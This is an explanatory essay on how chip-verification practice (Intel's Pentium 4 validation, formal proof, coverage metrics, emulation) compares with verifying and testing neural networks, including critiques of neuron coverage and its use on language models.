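# What billion-transistor chip verification can teach about assuring neural networks

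## What a chip and a neural network have in common, and what it means to check one

Chip verification is the part of chip design in which engineers check, before the chip is manufactured, whether the design does what it should. On large projects it can take more time than the rest of the design work. NVIDIA says that Rubin, its processor for AI workloads, has 336 billion transistors (microscopic electrical switches). No single person understands a chip like that, but companies still release them because the industry has developed ways, over several decades, to check a design piece by piece and level by level.

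Artificial neural networks pose a similar problem. A network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which are numbers set by a training procedure rather than by hand. Large networks have billions of weights, and nobody can tell what a network will do by reading them. Whether the chip industry's methods could help depends on what each method requires, and therefore on how people make chips and networks.

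### How engineers describe a chip

Engineers describe a chip several times, adding detail each time. They begin with a specification, a precise statement of what the chip must do. For arithmetic, much of this specification already exists. *Floating-Point Verification* (Harrison, 2007), an Intel survey of the field, notes that an IEEE standard almost completely specifies many operations on floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation.

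The next stage is the register-transfer level (RTL), which is code in a language such as Verilog. For each tick of the chip's clock, it specifies which values the chip reads from its registers (small stores that hold a number between ticks), what it computes from them and where it puts the results. A synthesis program translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. A gate is a handful of transistors that computes one simple function, such as AND, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Other programs then place the gates and route the wires to produce the layout, the geometric pattern that the factory prints. Engineers call sending the layout to the factory tape-out, and mistakes that remain after it can be very expensive. In the 1990s, Intel set aside about $475 million after some early Pentium processors turned out to divide incorrectly in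 rare cases.

The specification of a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers is a line of arithmetic, and its RTL is also one line, with a plus sign between two names. The simplest netlist for it has about 160 gates, five for each bit, and a fast version has more. Someone who saw only the gates would struggle to tell that they add. But the engineers checking the circuit also have the RTL, the name of the block, and the meaning of every wire at its edge.

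### How a network computes

The basic part of a network is the neuron. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. A very common choice is the ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the layer before. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, a paper on proving properties of networks, write the rule for layer *i* as

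V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i)

where V_i is the list of activations in the layer, W_i the table of weights and B_i the list of biases.

People choose the computation graph, meaning the operations and the order in which data flows between them. Training sets the weights. A training program typically starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The transformers behind today's language models use other operations too, but they also consist of a graph chosen by people and weights set by training.

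### Testing and proof

To verify a system is to compare two things: an implementation, which is what somebody built, and a specification. With only one of the two there is nothing to check. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, put the comparison for a network *f* into a formula:

φ(x) ∧ f(x) = y ⟹ ψ(y)

For every input x that meets condition φ, the output y must meet condition ψ. For example, φ might require each pixel of x to differ only slightly from the matching pixel in a given picture of a handwritten 7, and ψ might require the network to still output "7". If ψ can depend on x as well as y, the formula also covers an adder, whose output must be the correctly rounded sum of its inputs.

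Testing runs the implementation on some inputs and checks the results. Formal verification proves that the property holds for every allowed input. There are often too many inputs to test them all. A floating-point adder that takes two 80-bit operands has 2^160 possible input pairs, about 10^48. Harrison (2012), in *Formal verification of floating-point arithmetic at Intel*, uses this figure to explain why Intel turned to proof. Exhaustive testing is impractical even for much smaller operands. Pouarz and Agrawal, who worked on processors from the chip designer Arm, report in *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking* that trying every pair of 16-bit operands takes 150 days of processor time. Each pair of 32-bit operands has 32 more bits, so trying every pair at the same speed would take well over a billion years. Their proof for a 32-bit adder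 ran in less than an hour.

A proof can do this because it covers many cases at once, the way a line of algebra covers every number. But the cases have to be grouped somehow, and networks make that hard. Katz and colleagues worked on a family of small networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. For a given input, each ReLU is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it outputs zero). Once the on/off pattern is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods can handle quickly. But 300 ReLUs allow up to 2^300 patterns, around 10^90. Many of these can never occur, and a good solver discards most of the rest in bulk, but a proof that checked them one at a time would be as impractical as exhaustive testing.

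Proof also has a limit. Harrison describes a chain that runs from the actual requirements, meaning what people really want, to the specification, then to a mathematical model of the design, and finally to the physical object. Proof connects only the model and the specification. No proof about logic gates would have caught the fault found in 1978, when some Intel memory chips lost data because their ceramic packaging gave off alpha particles. The packaging factory stood on a river downstream from the waste of an old uranium mine.

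### A neuron as a circuit

To save power and time, engineers often quantise a network before deploying it, by replacing its high-precision numbers with whole numbers of a few bits each. Henzinger and colleagues give the exact arithmetic of a quantised neuron, which computes the weighted sum of its inputs, divides it by a power of two, rounds down, and clamps the result to a fixed range.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each a whole number from 0 to 3, so that two wires are enough to carry each one. Let the weights be 3 and −2 and the bias 1:

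s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1
t = s/2, rounded down
y = t, but 0 if t is negative and 3 if t is above 3

The circuit needs no multiplier. Three times x₁ is x₁ plus twice x₁, and doubling a binary number just shifts its digits one place to the left, which a circuit does by connecting each wire one position over. So one adder produces 3x₁. A second subtracts 2x₂, since subtraction is addition with the bits flipped and a 1 added, and a third adds the bias. Halving and rounding down means leaving off the last wire. A comparator then tests whether the result lies outside the range from 0 to 3, and if so the circuit outputs the nearer limit. These are the outputs for all 16 inputs:

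| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 2 | x₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁ = 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **x₁ = 1** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **x₁ = 2** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **x₁ = 3** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose an engineer claims that this neuron's output is at most 1 whenever x₁ is no larger than x₂. Ten of the inputs meet this condition, and the claim fails for only one of them, x₁ = x₂ = 3, where the output is 2. Testing five of the ten at random would miss the failure half the time. To prove or disprove the claim, the engineer adds a few gates that compute a single bit, which is 1 exactly when an input meets the condition and the output exceeds the claimed limit. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical constraints, then searches for an input that makes this bit 1. Here it would return x₁ = x₂ = 3. If the engineer weakens the claim to "at most 2", the solver reports that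 no such input exists, which amounts to a proof of the weaker claim.

Without rounding, the neuron's output is always positive when x₁ = 2, and its lowest value is 0.5. Rounding reduces the output to 0 when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. So "the output is positive whenever x₁ is 2" is true of the idealised neuron but false of the one that would run on a device. The same problem occurs in real networks. Henzinger and colleagues cite researchers who constructed inputs that fool the floating-point version of a network whose idealised version had passed verification.

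The translation works for whole networks. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017) applied it in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* to the extreme case in which every weight and activation is a single bit. Multiplication becomes a gate that outputs 1 if its two inputs agree, and the neuron counts the agreements and outputs 1 if they make up at least half. The researchers wrote such networks in Verilog, ran ordinary chip-design tools on them and gave the result to a SAT solver. For a traffic-sign network with 2,352 one-bit inputs and three hidden layers of 500 neurons, the solver proved in about half an hour that no input makes the network at least 95% confident of two different signs at once. When the threshold was 60%, the solver ran for 90 minutes without an answer. With layers of 1,000 neurons, the plain translation ran out of memory, and the method worked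 only after the researchers merged counting circuits that several neurons could share.

When each number has several bits, researchers mostly use SMT solvers, which handle arithmetic on fixed-width numbers as well as plain logic. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) notes that low-level improvements to the encoding make these solvers considerably faster. Henzinger and colleagues made their own improvements, which cut the median solving time on images of handwritten digits by a factor of more than 500. But their test network had only 52,650 parameters, and for the largest image changes they tried, the solver settled just 56% of the cases.

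Some of this difficulty is inherent. Katz and colleagues showed that checking a ReLU network over the real numbers is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Henzinger and colleagues proved that checking a quantised network is PSPACE-hard, which theorists believe is worse. But their proof relies on neurons with outputs far wider than the 4 to 8 bits of a typical quantised network, so it may not explain much of the slowness in practice. Cheng and colleagues showed that for one-bit networks the problem is again NP-complete.

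People have also built a large network as a physical circuit. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes the HC1, a chip from the startup Taalas with one language model, Llama 3.1 8B, largely hard-wired into it. In *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model combines 3-bit and 6-bit parameters. It has 8 billion parameters, about 150,000 times as many as the network that Henzinger and colleagues could only partly check.

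### Designed and learned structure

A quantised network is therefore a logic circuit, and so is a floating-point network, though a much larger one. In principle, every method for checking logic circuits applies to both. We don't yet know which methods remain practical, and which still give meaningful results, when nobody designed the network's internal parts.

Chip engineers rely heavily on hierarchical abstraction. They check a block, then replace it with a simpler model that allows everything the block can do, so any safety property they prove for the model also holds for the block. Engineers working one level up can then ignore the gates. Intel proved part of its Core i7 processor correct in roughly this way.

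Equivalence checking proves that two descriptions of a computation, such as the RTL and the netlist, give the same output for every input. It requires one description that somebody already trusts, but in principle it requires no insight into why either one works.

Where proof would take too much time or computation, engineers test instead and use coverage to judge their progress. Coverage is the share of a predefined list of situations or parts that the tests have exercised. High coverage means little if the list leaves out important situations or parts.

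The blocks, the trusted descriptions and the lists mostly come from designed structure, meaning the parts, interfaces and purposes that people chose and documented before they built the system. Harrison observes that hardware has a lot of this structure, partly because limits on wiring and timing make it impossible to design "spaghetti hardware". Pouarz and Agrawal used it to prove an Arm multiplier correct, which their tool could not do in reasonable time from the inputs and outputs alone. They cut the design around the unit that multiplies the digits, which they could find because the designers had made it a separate part. They then went through that unit one bit at a time, following the known way such multipliers build up a product. For 64-bit numbers, this took 99 separate proofs, most of them quick.

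A trained network also has some designed structure, its computation graph. The rest is learned structure, meaning whatever organisation training leaves in the weights, which nobody chose or documented. Katz and colleagues consider manual reasoning about large networks impossible for this reason. In Henzinger and colleagues' test network, a person chose to put 64 neurons in the first hidden layer, but nobody chose what the twenty-third responds to, and no document states what the next layer may assume about its output. An engineer could still split the network at that point, but would first have to work out what to prove about each part.

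## How Intel tested the Pentium 4, and how far larger chips are tested today

Intel published unusually detailed figures on how it tested the Pentium 4, which it launched in November 2000. The chip had 42 million transistors and more than a million lines of RTL. Almost none of the implementation came from earlier processors. Ten people who had worked on an earlier design, the Pentium Pro, formed the core of the validation team, which looked for mistakes before tape-out. Intel hired about sixty more people for the team in 1997 and 1998, most of them new graduates.

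By tape-out in December 1999, Intel's engineers had recorded 7,855 bugs in the chip's logic:

| How Intel found them | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Simulating one cluster at a time | 3,411 |
| Simulating the whole chip | 2,398 |
| Reading the code | 1,554 |
| Formal verification, equivalence checking and other methods | 492 |

A simulator is a program that works out, tick by tick, what value each register in the RTL would hold. It is very slow. On Pentium III computers, the full chip ran at 3 to 5 clock cycles per second, while the finished chip ran at 1.4 or 1.5 billion. Intel kept several thousand computers busy around the clock and still simulated only 5 to 6 billion cycles a week, counting the runs of single clusters. The total by tape-out was about 2.4 × 10^11 cycles. A 1 GHz processor, which runs a billion cycles per second, gets through that many in about four minutes. (Intel's own comparison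 was two minutes, apparently a slip.)

So testing would probably have missed a bug that appears once an hour in ordinary use, unless someone had deliberately set up the conditions that trigger it.

### One cluster at a time

Intel divided the processor into six clusters, large blocks with documented interfaces. One held all the units that execute instructions. The microcode, a set of small built-in programs that carry out the more complicated instructions, counted as a seventh cluster. For each cluster, engineers wrote a cluster test environment, software that imitates the cluster's neighbours in the simulation, feeds it inputs and checks its outputs.

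The main benefit of testing a cluster on its own was control over its inputs. A Pentium 4 breaks each program instruction into smaller ones and runs them in whatever order the data allows. Suppose an engineer wants to know what happens when two particular requests reach the memory cluster on the same clock tick. Writing a program that makes this happen is hard, because the rest of the chip reorders operations before they reach the cluster. In the cluster's own test environment, the engineer can send the two requests directly.

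Testing each cluster separately also saved time. Intel needed more than six months to assemble a full-chip model that mostly worked, but cluster tests could begin as soon as there was code for a single unit. Later, a serious bug in one cluster didn't hold up testing of the others. Every change to the RTL had to pass at cluster level before it went into the full-chip model.

All this depends on designed structure, because whoever writes the environment for a cluster has to know where the cluster ends, what its neighbours can send it and what it should send back. People got this wrong even with documents to consult. The environments had many bugs, which Intel left out of its count of 7,855. When Intel studied how bugs had got into the design, it attributed 11.4% to miscommunication, including designers' wrong ideas about what another unit was doing. Only carelessness, such as typing and copying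 errors, caused more (12.7%).

An engineer could test a network's layer alone in the same way, but without any such documents to consult.

One of Intel's checks needed much less knowledge of the design. The Pentium 4 saves power by switching off the clock in idle parts of the chip, under about 350 different conditions. Intel required that this never change the chip's behaviour, so its engineers ran the same tests with the feature on and off and compared the results cycle by cycle. The same approach works for comparing a neural network with a compressed copy, at least on the inputs tested.

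### Measuring coverage

Most tests of the chip's internal workings came from directed random generators. An engineer sets the odds, for instance by asking for many reads and writes to the same few memory addresses, and the generator chooses the rest at random. This produces far more tests than people could write by hand, but the generator can easily spend weeks on the same few situations and never reach others. Intel used coverage to find out whether that was happening.

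For example, two units might be connected by a queue with eight slots. The engineers list the situations they want the tests to reach: the queue is empty, the queue is full, a request arrives when it is full, or one request arrives on the same tick as another leaves. For each situation they write a monitor, a few lines of code that check the simulated signals and record whether it has occurred. After a night of random tests, they look for situations that never occurred. If the queue never filled up, they change the odds so that requests arrive faster, or write a test specifically to fill it.

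By tape-out, when the design went to the factory, Intel's tests had reached almost 90% of the nearly 2.5 million conditions it was tracking inside single units, and 75% of the more than 250,000 that involved several units. That left roughly 300,000 conditions that no test had reached. The engineers had not aimed for 100% coverage, and they judged whether the chip was ready partly by the combination of cycles run, coverage gained and bugs found.

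Measuring coverage could also show that a set of tests was much narrower than its writers believed. Intel had written more than 12,000 new test programs to explore everything the instruction set allows, but engineers found that they took less than 10% of the paths through the microcode. Many of the missing paths dealt with memory faults, such as the page fault, which happens when a program tries to use data that is not currently in main memory. The test writers had deliberately set up memory to avoid such faults, because handling them takes many cycles and the simulator ran at about three cycles per second. The engineers changed the tests to cause the faults, and found several bugs in logic that no test had touched before.

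People who treat high coverage as evidence that a chip works assume that tests which reach the listed situations also exercise the unlisted ones well enough. Any list includes only a tiny fraction of the states a processor can be in.

The assumption is reasonable where a designer has written one rule for many cases. If the queue works when it is empty, half full and full, it probably also works with three requests in it, because the same few lines of RTL handle every case. The assumption is much less safe for arithmetic. The Pentium 4's multiplier had a bug that could make it round incorrectly, but only in one rounding mode and only when both operands contained certain bit patterns. Intel estimated that random operands would trigger it about once in 5 × 10^20 tries. Even if every simulated cycle in the project had tried a new random multiplication, the chance of finding the bug would have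 been about one in two billion. Intel caught it by formal proof, and thought it might otherwise have faced a recall like the one after the 1994 division bug.

Other bugs did get through. Intel (2008) lists the Pentium 4's known errata, which are design errors that can make the processor deviate from its published specification. There were about 40 at launch, and the numbering had reached 104 by June 2006, though some later ones belong to later versions of the chip. Several early errata require two uncommon events at once. For example, the processor could hang when a correctable error coincided with a snoop, a check of the processor's cache on behalf of another device. If a coverage list has these events as separate entries, tests can cover both without ever combining them.

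Intel's lists came from people who knew what each unit was for and where it was likely to go wrong. Nobody has that knowledge of trained networks, so researchers have tried counting neurons instead.

### Chips with billions of transistors

NVIDIA's Rubin has 8,000 times as many transistors as the Pentium 4, and no company could hire 8,000 times as many engineers to check it. But much of a chip like this consists of copies of the same blocks. NVIDIA lists 224 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that do most of the computing, each with four units for multiplying matrices. Once engineers have checked the RTL of one multiprocessor, they don't need to check it again for the other 223.

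Data on other chips allow only a rough estimate of how much of Rubin is replicated. *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025), an article by NVIDIA's competitor Cerebras, suggests that caches, memory controllers and internal connections take up perhaps as much as 50% of a processor's area. If that holds for Rubin, and if transistors are spread evenly over the area, then at least half of the 336 billion are in the multiprocessors. Each multiprocessor would then have at least 750 million, about eighteen times as many as a Pentium 4, so the part that engineers have to check once is still large. Caches also consist mostly of identical memory cells, which raises the replicated share further. But the copying is less regular at higher levels. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*, NVIDIA's diagram shows the multiprocessors in eight groups, some with 30 members and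 others with 26.

Cerebras' chips are an extreme case of replication. The latest, described in the company's *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale*, is the largest chip in the world. It is the size of a dinner plate and has 4 trillion transistors. Cerebras lists the closely related WSE-3 as having 970,000 cores of about 0.05 square millimetres each, which together cover nearly the entire surface. Dividing 4 trillion transistors among that many cores gives around 4 million per core, a tenth of the number in a Pentium 4.

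Correct cores don't guarantee a working chip, because a million of them could still wait for one another forever. The designers made the chip easier to check by restricting how cores can interact. In the previous generation, each core's router connects only to the core itself and its four neighbours, and messages follow routes fixed in advance (Cerebras, 2023). The cores share a design, but each has its own manufacturing defects, which chipmakers handle separately by switching off faulty cores. NVIDIA's H100, for example, has 144 multiprocessors, of which 132 are active in the product.

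Network layers repeat in a different way. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Taalas built into its chip, has 32 layers that perform the same operations in the same order, but training gives each layer its own values for about 218 million weights. An engineer can check the code for all 32 layers by checking it once, but one who worked out what the weights of one layer do would still have to work out the other 31. There is some true repetition within a layer, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text.

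The two kinds of repetition are separate on Cerebras' hardware. The company stores a model's weights outside the chip and streams them in one layer at a time, so every layer runs on the same cores. The engineers who verified the core had to show that it correctly multiplies any numbers it receives, but the specification never covered whether the weights make a good model.

Chip companies also reuse work from one chip to the next. Microcode caused over 30% of the bugs in the Pentium Pro, for which Intel had to develop many of the microcode algorithms from scratch. Intel reused many of those algorithms in the Pentium 4, and microcode's share of the bugs fell below 14%. Today designers routinely reuse whole blocks, such as memory controllers, or buy them from other companies.

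Test environments can also be reused if people write them in a standard way. The usual standard is the Universal Verification Methodology (UVM), a code library with a set of conventions. An environment typically has one component that generates inputs, one that turns them into signals on the block's wires, one that monitors the wires, and one that compares the results with the expected results. When the block becomes part of a larger design, the blocks around it replace the first two components, but the other two can still be used. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes simulation with random tests and coverage as still the dominant approach, and warns that no single coverage measure can establish that verification is complete.

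The biggest change since the Pentium 4 is in the speed of testing. Engineers can test a design on an emulator, a machine full of special chips that they configure to behave like the design's gates. Cadence says its current emulator can handle designs of up to 48 billion gates. NVIDIA's Rubin chip has more than 40 billion, according to Flaherty's *Nvidia taps Cadence power analysis tool as it respins Rubin chip*, so it should just fit. NVIDIA used Cadence's emulators on Blackwell, the generation before Rubin.

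Prototypes made of field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic can be reconfigured after manufacture, are faster still. Siemens (2026), which sells these prototypes, announced in April that it and NVIDIA had run tens of trillions of cycles of a design within a few days. That is at least forty times as many as Intel ran in the whole Pentium 4 project. But a chip running at 2 GHz completes ten trillion cycles in less than an hour and a half, so a new processor will probably run more cycles on its first day of use than were run in all its testing. Engineers can also see less of what happens inside a prototype, which is one reason they continue to use slower methods. NVIDIA still runs logic simulation, formal verification and large batches of repeated tests on ordinary processors.

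Neural networks are easier to test in large quantities. A trained network already runs at full speed and doesn't have to be manufactured first, so a company can try as many inputs as it can pay for. But its testers don't have a list like Intel's, which they could use to find out what those inputs missed.

### How often the first silicon works

Companies still seldom get a chip right at the first attempt, to judge by a survey that Siemens' chip-design software division runs with Wilson Research Group. The latest edition, Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), included 320 participants who worked on IC/ASIC projects, meaning chips with logic that is fixed at manufacture. Only 5% of them reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough to go into production. In 2024 the figure was 14.4%, as Harry Foster, the company's chief scientist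 for verification, notes in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

These numbers call for caution. If all 320 answered the question, 5% is just 16 people. Siemens also sells verification tools and benefits when chip companies worry about verification. The longer trend is less clear. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Foster put the historical rate at around 30%, followed by 24% and then 14%, but the drop to 14% coincided with a change in how the survey found its participants. Until 2022 they came from industry lists, including the membership of a Siemens training site, and since 2024 they have come from a commercial sample provider. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* therefore advises against treating figures from before and after the change as exact equivalents. The fall from 14.4% to 5% is more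 reliable because both surveys recruited in the same way.

Foster acknowledges that the survey can't establish why the rate fell. Many respondents work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Logic errors are still a major reason for manufacturing a corrected version of a chip, known as a respin, but respondents also mentioned firmware, power, timing, safety and security.

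A respin is also a much smaller failure than selling a faulty chip. The Pentium 4 apparently wouldn't have counted as a first-silicon success either, since its first tape-out was its A version and the earliest version in Intel's list of errata is B2. But its first silicon worked well enough for Intel to qualify the processor for production ten months later, a company record for a new design of this kind. Rubin seems to have needed a respin too, judging by Flaherty's headline.

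Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* argues that the risk has moved from individual blocks to the interactions between them. It says a product can still fail when hardware, software and power management interact under real conditions, even if every block is correct and coverage is complete. The survey isn't detailed enough to confirm this, but Intel's experience with the Pentium 4 fits it. Its tests reached a smaller share of the listed conditions between units than within them, and Intel found 2,398 bugs in the full-chip model, even though changes entered that model only after passing their cluster tests.

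## Neuron coverage: measuring which parts of a network the tests have exercised

Programmers who test ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run. Code coverage is cruder than the lists Intel's engineers wrote for the Pentium 4, but it doesn't require anyone to write a list, because the program already supplies the lines to check. It is close to useless for a neural network, because the code that runs a typical network performs the same multiplications and additions in the same order for every input, so a single input can execute every line.

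In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed counting the neurons that tests activate instead of the lines of code they execute. They ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks, including image classifiers, steering systems for cars and malware detectors. The ten inputs executed 100% of the code for every network but activated at most 34% of the neurons, and only 0.3% in one large image classifier.

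### Counting neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. For a set of tests T and a threshold t,

coverage(T) = (number of neurons whose activation is above t for some input in T) / (number of neurons)

Suppose a network has four neurons, and three tests produce these activations:

| Neuron | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Highest |
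|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, input 1 covers A and C, input 2 adds B, and input 3 adds nothing, so the tests cover three of the four neurons, or 75%. Coverage falls to 50% with a threshold of 0.5 and to 25% with a threshold of 0.75.

Nobody has a principled way to choose the threshold, and coverage depends heavily on it in real networks too. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, measured a 16-layer image classifier on one fixed set of tests. Coverage was 88.5% with a threshold of 0.3 and 19.6% with a threshold of 0.9. Differences in threshold probably explain some of the conflicting reports in the field. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random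 inputs covered almost every neuron, while Pei and colleagues needed 10,000 images of handwritten digits to cover 57.7% of a network with only 52 neurons.

Pei and colleagues also used coverage to search for errors. They compared three networks trained for the same task, so they didn't need to know the right answers. Their program starts from an image that all three classify the same way and picks one of the networks. It then changes the image in small steps that lower that network's confidence in the original answer, keep the other two confident, and raise the activation of a neuron that no test has activated yet. The program stops when the networks disagree, since at least one of them must then be wrong.

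From 2,000 starting inputs, the search found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network. One steering network correctly turned left when shown a photograph of a road, but turned right, into the guardrail, when shown a slightly darker version of it.

It is much less clear that neuron coverage was responsible. Pei and colleagues ran the search on handwritten digits with and without the coverage term, three times each. The term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They considered the loss worthwhile because the images became more diverse. But they measured diversity as the distance between each new image and its starting image, which shows how much the search altered the image, not how much the errors differed from one another.

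### Finer measures

Other researchers soon divided the activations more finely. For k-multisection coverage, a program records each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data, splits this range into k equal sections, and calculates the share of sections the tests hit. If neuron B ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 4, the three tests above hit two of its four sections. Boundary coverage counts activations below or above the training range, and strong-activation coverage counts only those above it.

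For each test, surprise coverage measures how far the network's activations, taken together, are from those the training data produced. The tester sets a lower and an upper limit for this distance, divides the range between them into intervals, and counts how many the tests have hit.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a much stricter measure from software testing. If a program opens a valve when the pressure is high and the pump is on, MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself. The version for networks applies to pairs made up of a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the next. A pair is covered if, between two of the tests, the earlier neuron switches on or off, all others in its layer stay as they were, and the later neuron also switches. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each have a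 million such pairs. Checking them means comparing the tests two at a time, and 5,000 tests require about 12.5 million comparisons.

### Whether higher coverage finds more errors

These measures help find errors only if tests that raise coverage are also more likely to reveal errors. Early support for this link came from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network go wrong. Adding them to a test set tended to raise coverage.

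A short paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), offered another explanation. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial examples appeared throughout the finely divided space that the coverage measures define, while natural inputs were very sparse there. A program that searches for adversarial examples will therefore find them almost wherever it looks, so its success is little evidence about coverage.

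Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the assumption on a larger scale. They took two standard methods for making adversarial examples and added a term that rewards spreading activation more evenly over the neurons of a layer, which raises neuron coverage. By varying the strength of this term, the layers it applied to and other settings, they produced 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks, with more than 200,000 images in total. Then they calculated how coverage correlated with three things that a tester might want:

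| Desired property | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The tests make the network err | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| The images look natural | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| The network's answers are spread evenly over the categories | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Increasing coverage usually didn't help, and often seemed to do harm. The study is weaker evidence about tests not optimised for coverage, such as ordinary photographs. Harel-Canada and colleagues don't call the measure useless, and they point out that code coverage may also be a poor guide to finding defects in ordinary software.

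Retraining on the tests gave a similar result. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), researchers generated tests with a coverage-guided tool and trained the networks further on them. Coverage went up, but the networks' quality did not improve accordingly. The tool was also less effective than a standard attack that searches directly for errors and ignores coverage.

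### Neural Coverage and what a coverage measure must do

In 2023 Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed a measure called Neural Coverage, or NLC, which avoids thresholds altogether. For a single neuron it is the variance of the activations, meaning their average squared distance from the mean. For a layer of m neurons it also includes the covariance of every pair, which measures how far two neurons rise and fall together:

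NLC of a layer = (1/m²) × the sum of |cov(i, j)| over all neurons i and j

Here cov(i, i) is the variance of neuron i. The score for the whole network is the sum of its layers' scores. Yuan, Pang and Wang reported that NLC outperformed the earlier measures.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that NLC is not really a coverage measure. It says coverage should never fall when someone adds a test, because a new test can't undo what the old ones exercised. Coverage should also not depend on the order of the tests, and it should have a known maximum so that testers can tell how much remains to be done.

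They illustrate the problem using one neuron and four tests. Two tests produce activations of +10 and −10, so the mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, although the larger set contains every test in the smaller one and may well be better.

Yuan, Pang and Wang had noticed this, and offered a version that discards any test that would lower the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the other two are discarded and the score stays at 100. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when the larger activations are added. Kim and colleagues found the same effect in real networks when they shuffled the test images 20 times. The lowest score was 7% to 10% below the highest on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs,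 and 1% to 4% below it on a collection of simpler images.

NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell whether a score of 40 means nearly complete coverage or very little. In every network that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total score.

Two of the critics, Kim and Yoo, helped invent surprise coverage, a competing measure, but anyone can check the arithmetic about the variance. Plain neuron coverage meets all three of their requirements because it has a list of separate targets, as Intel's coverage did, and a neuron stays covered once any test has activated it. NLC has no such list because it was designed to describe activations more faithfully. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could still help guide a program that generates tests.

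### Coverage in language models

Most of this research used image classifiers. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures on transformer language models with up to 7 billion parameters. It left out the MC/DC-style measure because that measure takes too much computation.

They began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They then added either altered texts that changed the model's answer or similarly altered texts that did not. In one example, changing "medicine" to "medicwne" caused an error, while changing "How" to "Htow" did not. If coverage is sensitive to errors, adding the texts that changed the answer should raise it much more than adding the others.

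They raised it by only 0.32 percentage points more, on average, excluding the two versions of NLC (0.28 including them). The harmless alterations alone raised boundary coverage by about 20 points. So coverage rose mostly because the texts were new, whether or not the model got them wrong. Many of the small differences were statistically significant, which suggests there is some signal, but a tester could hardly use it.

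The results for diversity were better. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 real texts with sets they made by repeatedly making slight changes to a small sample of those texts. The measures ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations for classification, and in 44 of 55 across classification, translation and summarisation. (The paper gives the total as 56, but its tables contain 55.) In 30 of 33 cases, the measures also ranked a set with two categories of text first, an equally large set with one category second, and a smaller set with one category last.

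This is useful if, for example, a company has a million unlabelled texts and can afford to have people label a thousand. But the expected order is open to dispute. Yuan, Pang and Wang had used the same kind of comparison for images, and Kim and colleagues object that a set of noisy copies isn't always less diverse in the activations it produces. When they built such a set from 100 random images, the distribution of its activations was very close to that of the full set of 10,000. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) also found many existing measures insensitive to functional diversity. Yan and colleagues (2020), however, concluded that neuron-based measures and measures such as surprise coverage complement each other and have practical uses.

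Coverage can also guide a program that generates tests. Ren and colleagues altered texts at random, and in some runs kept those that raised coverage as starting points for further alterations. Each run produced 10,000 texts:

| Measure used as a guide | Texts that fooled the model |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong-activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
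| All three together | 2,045 |

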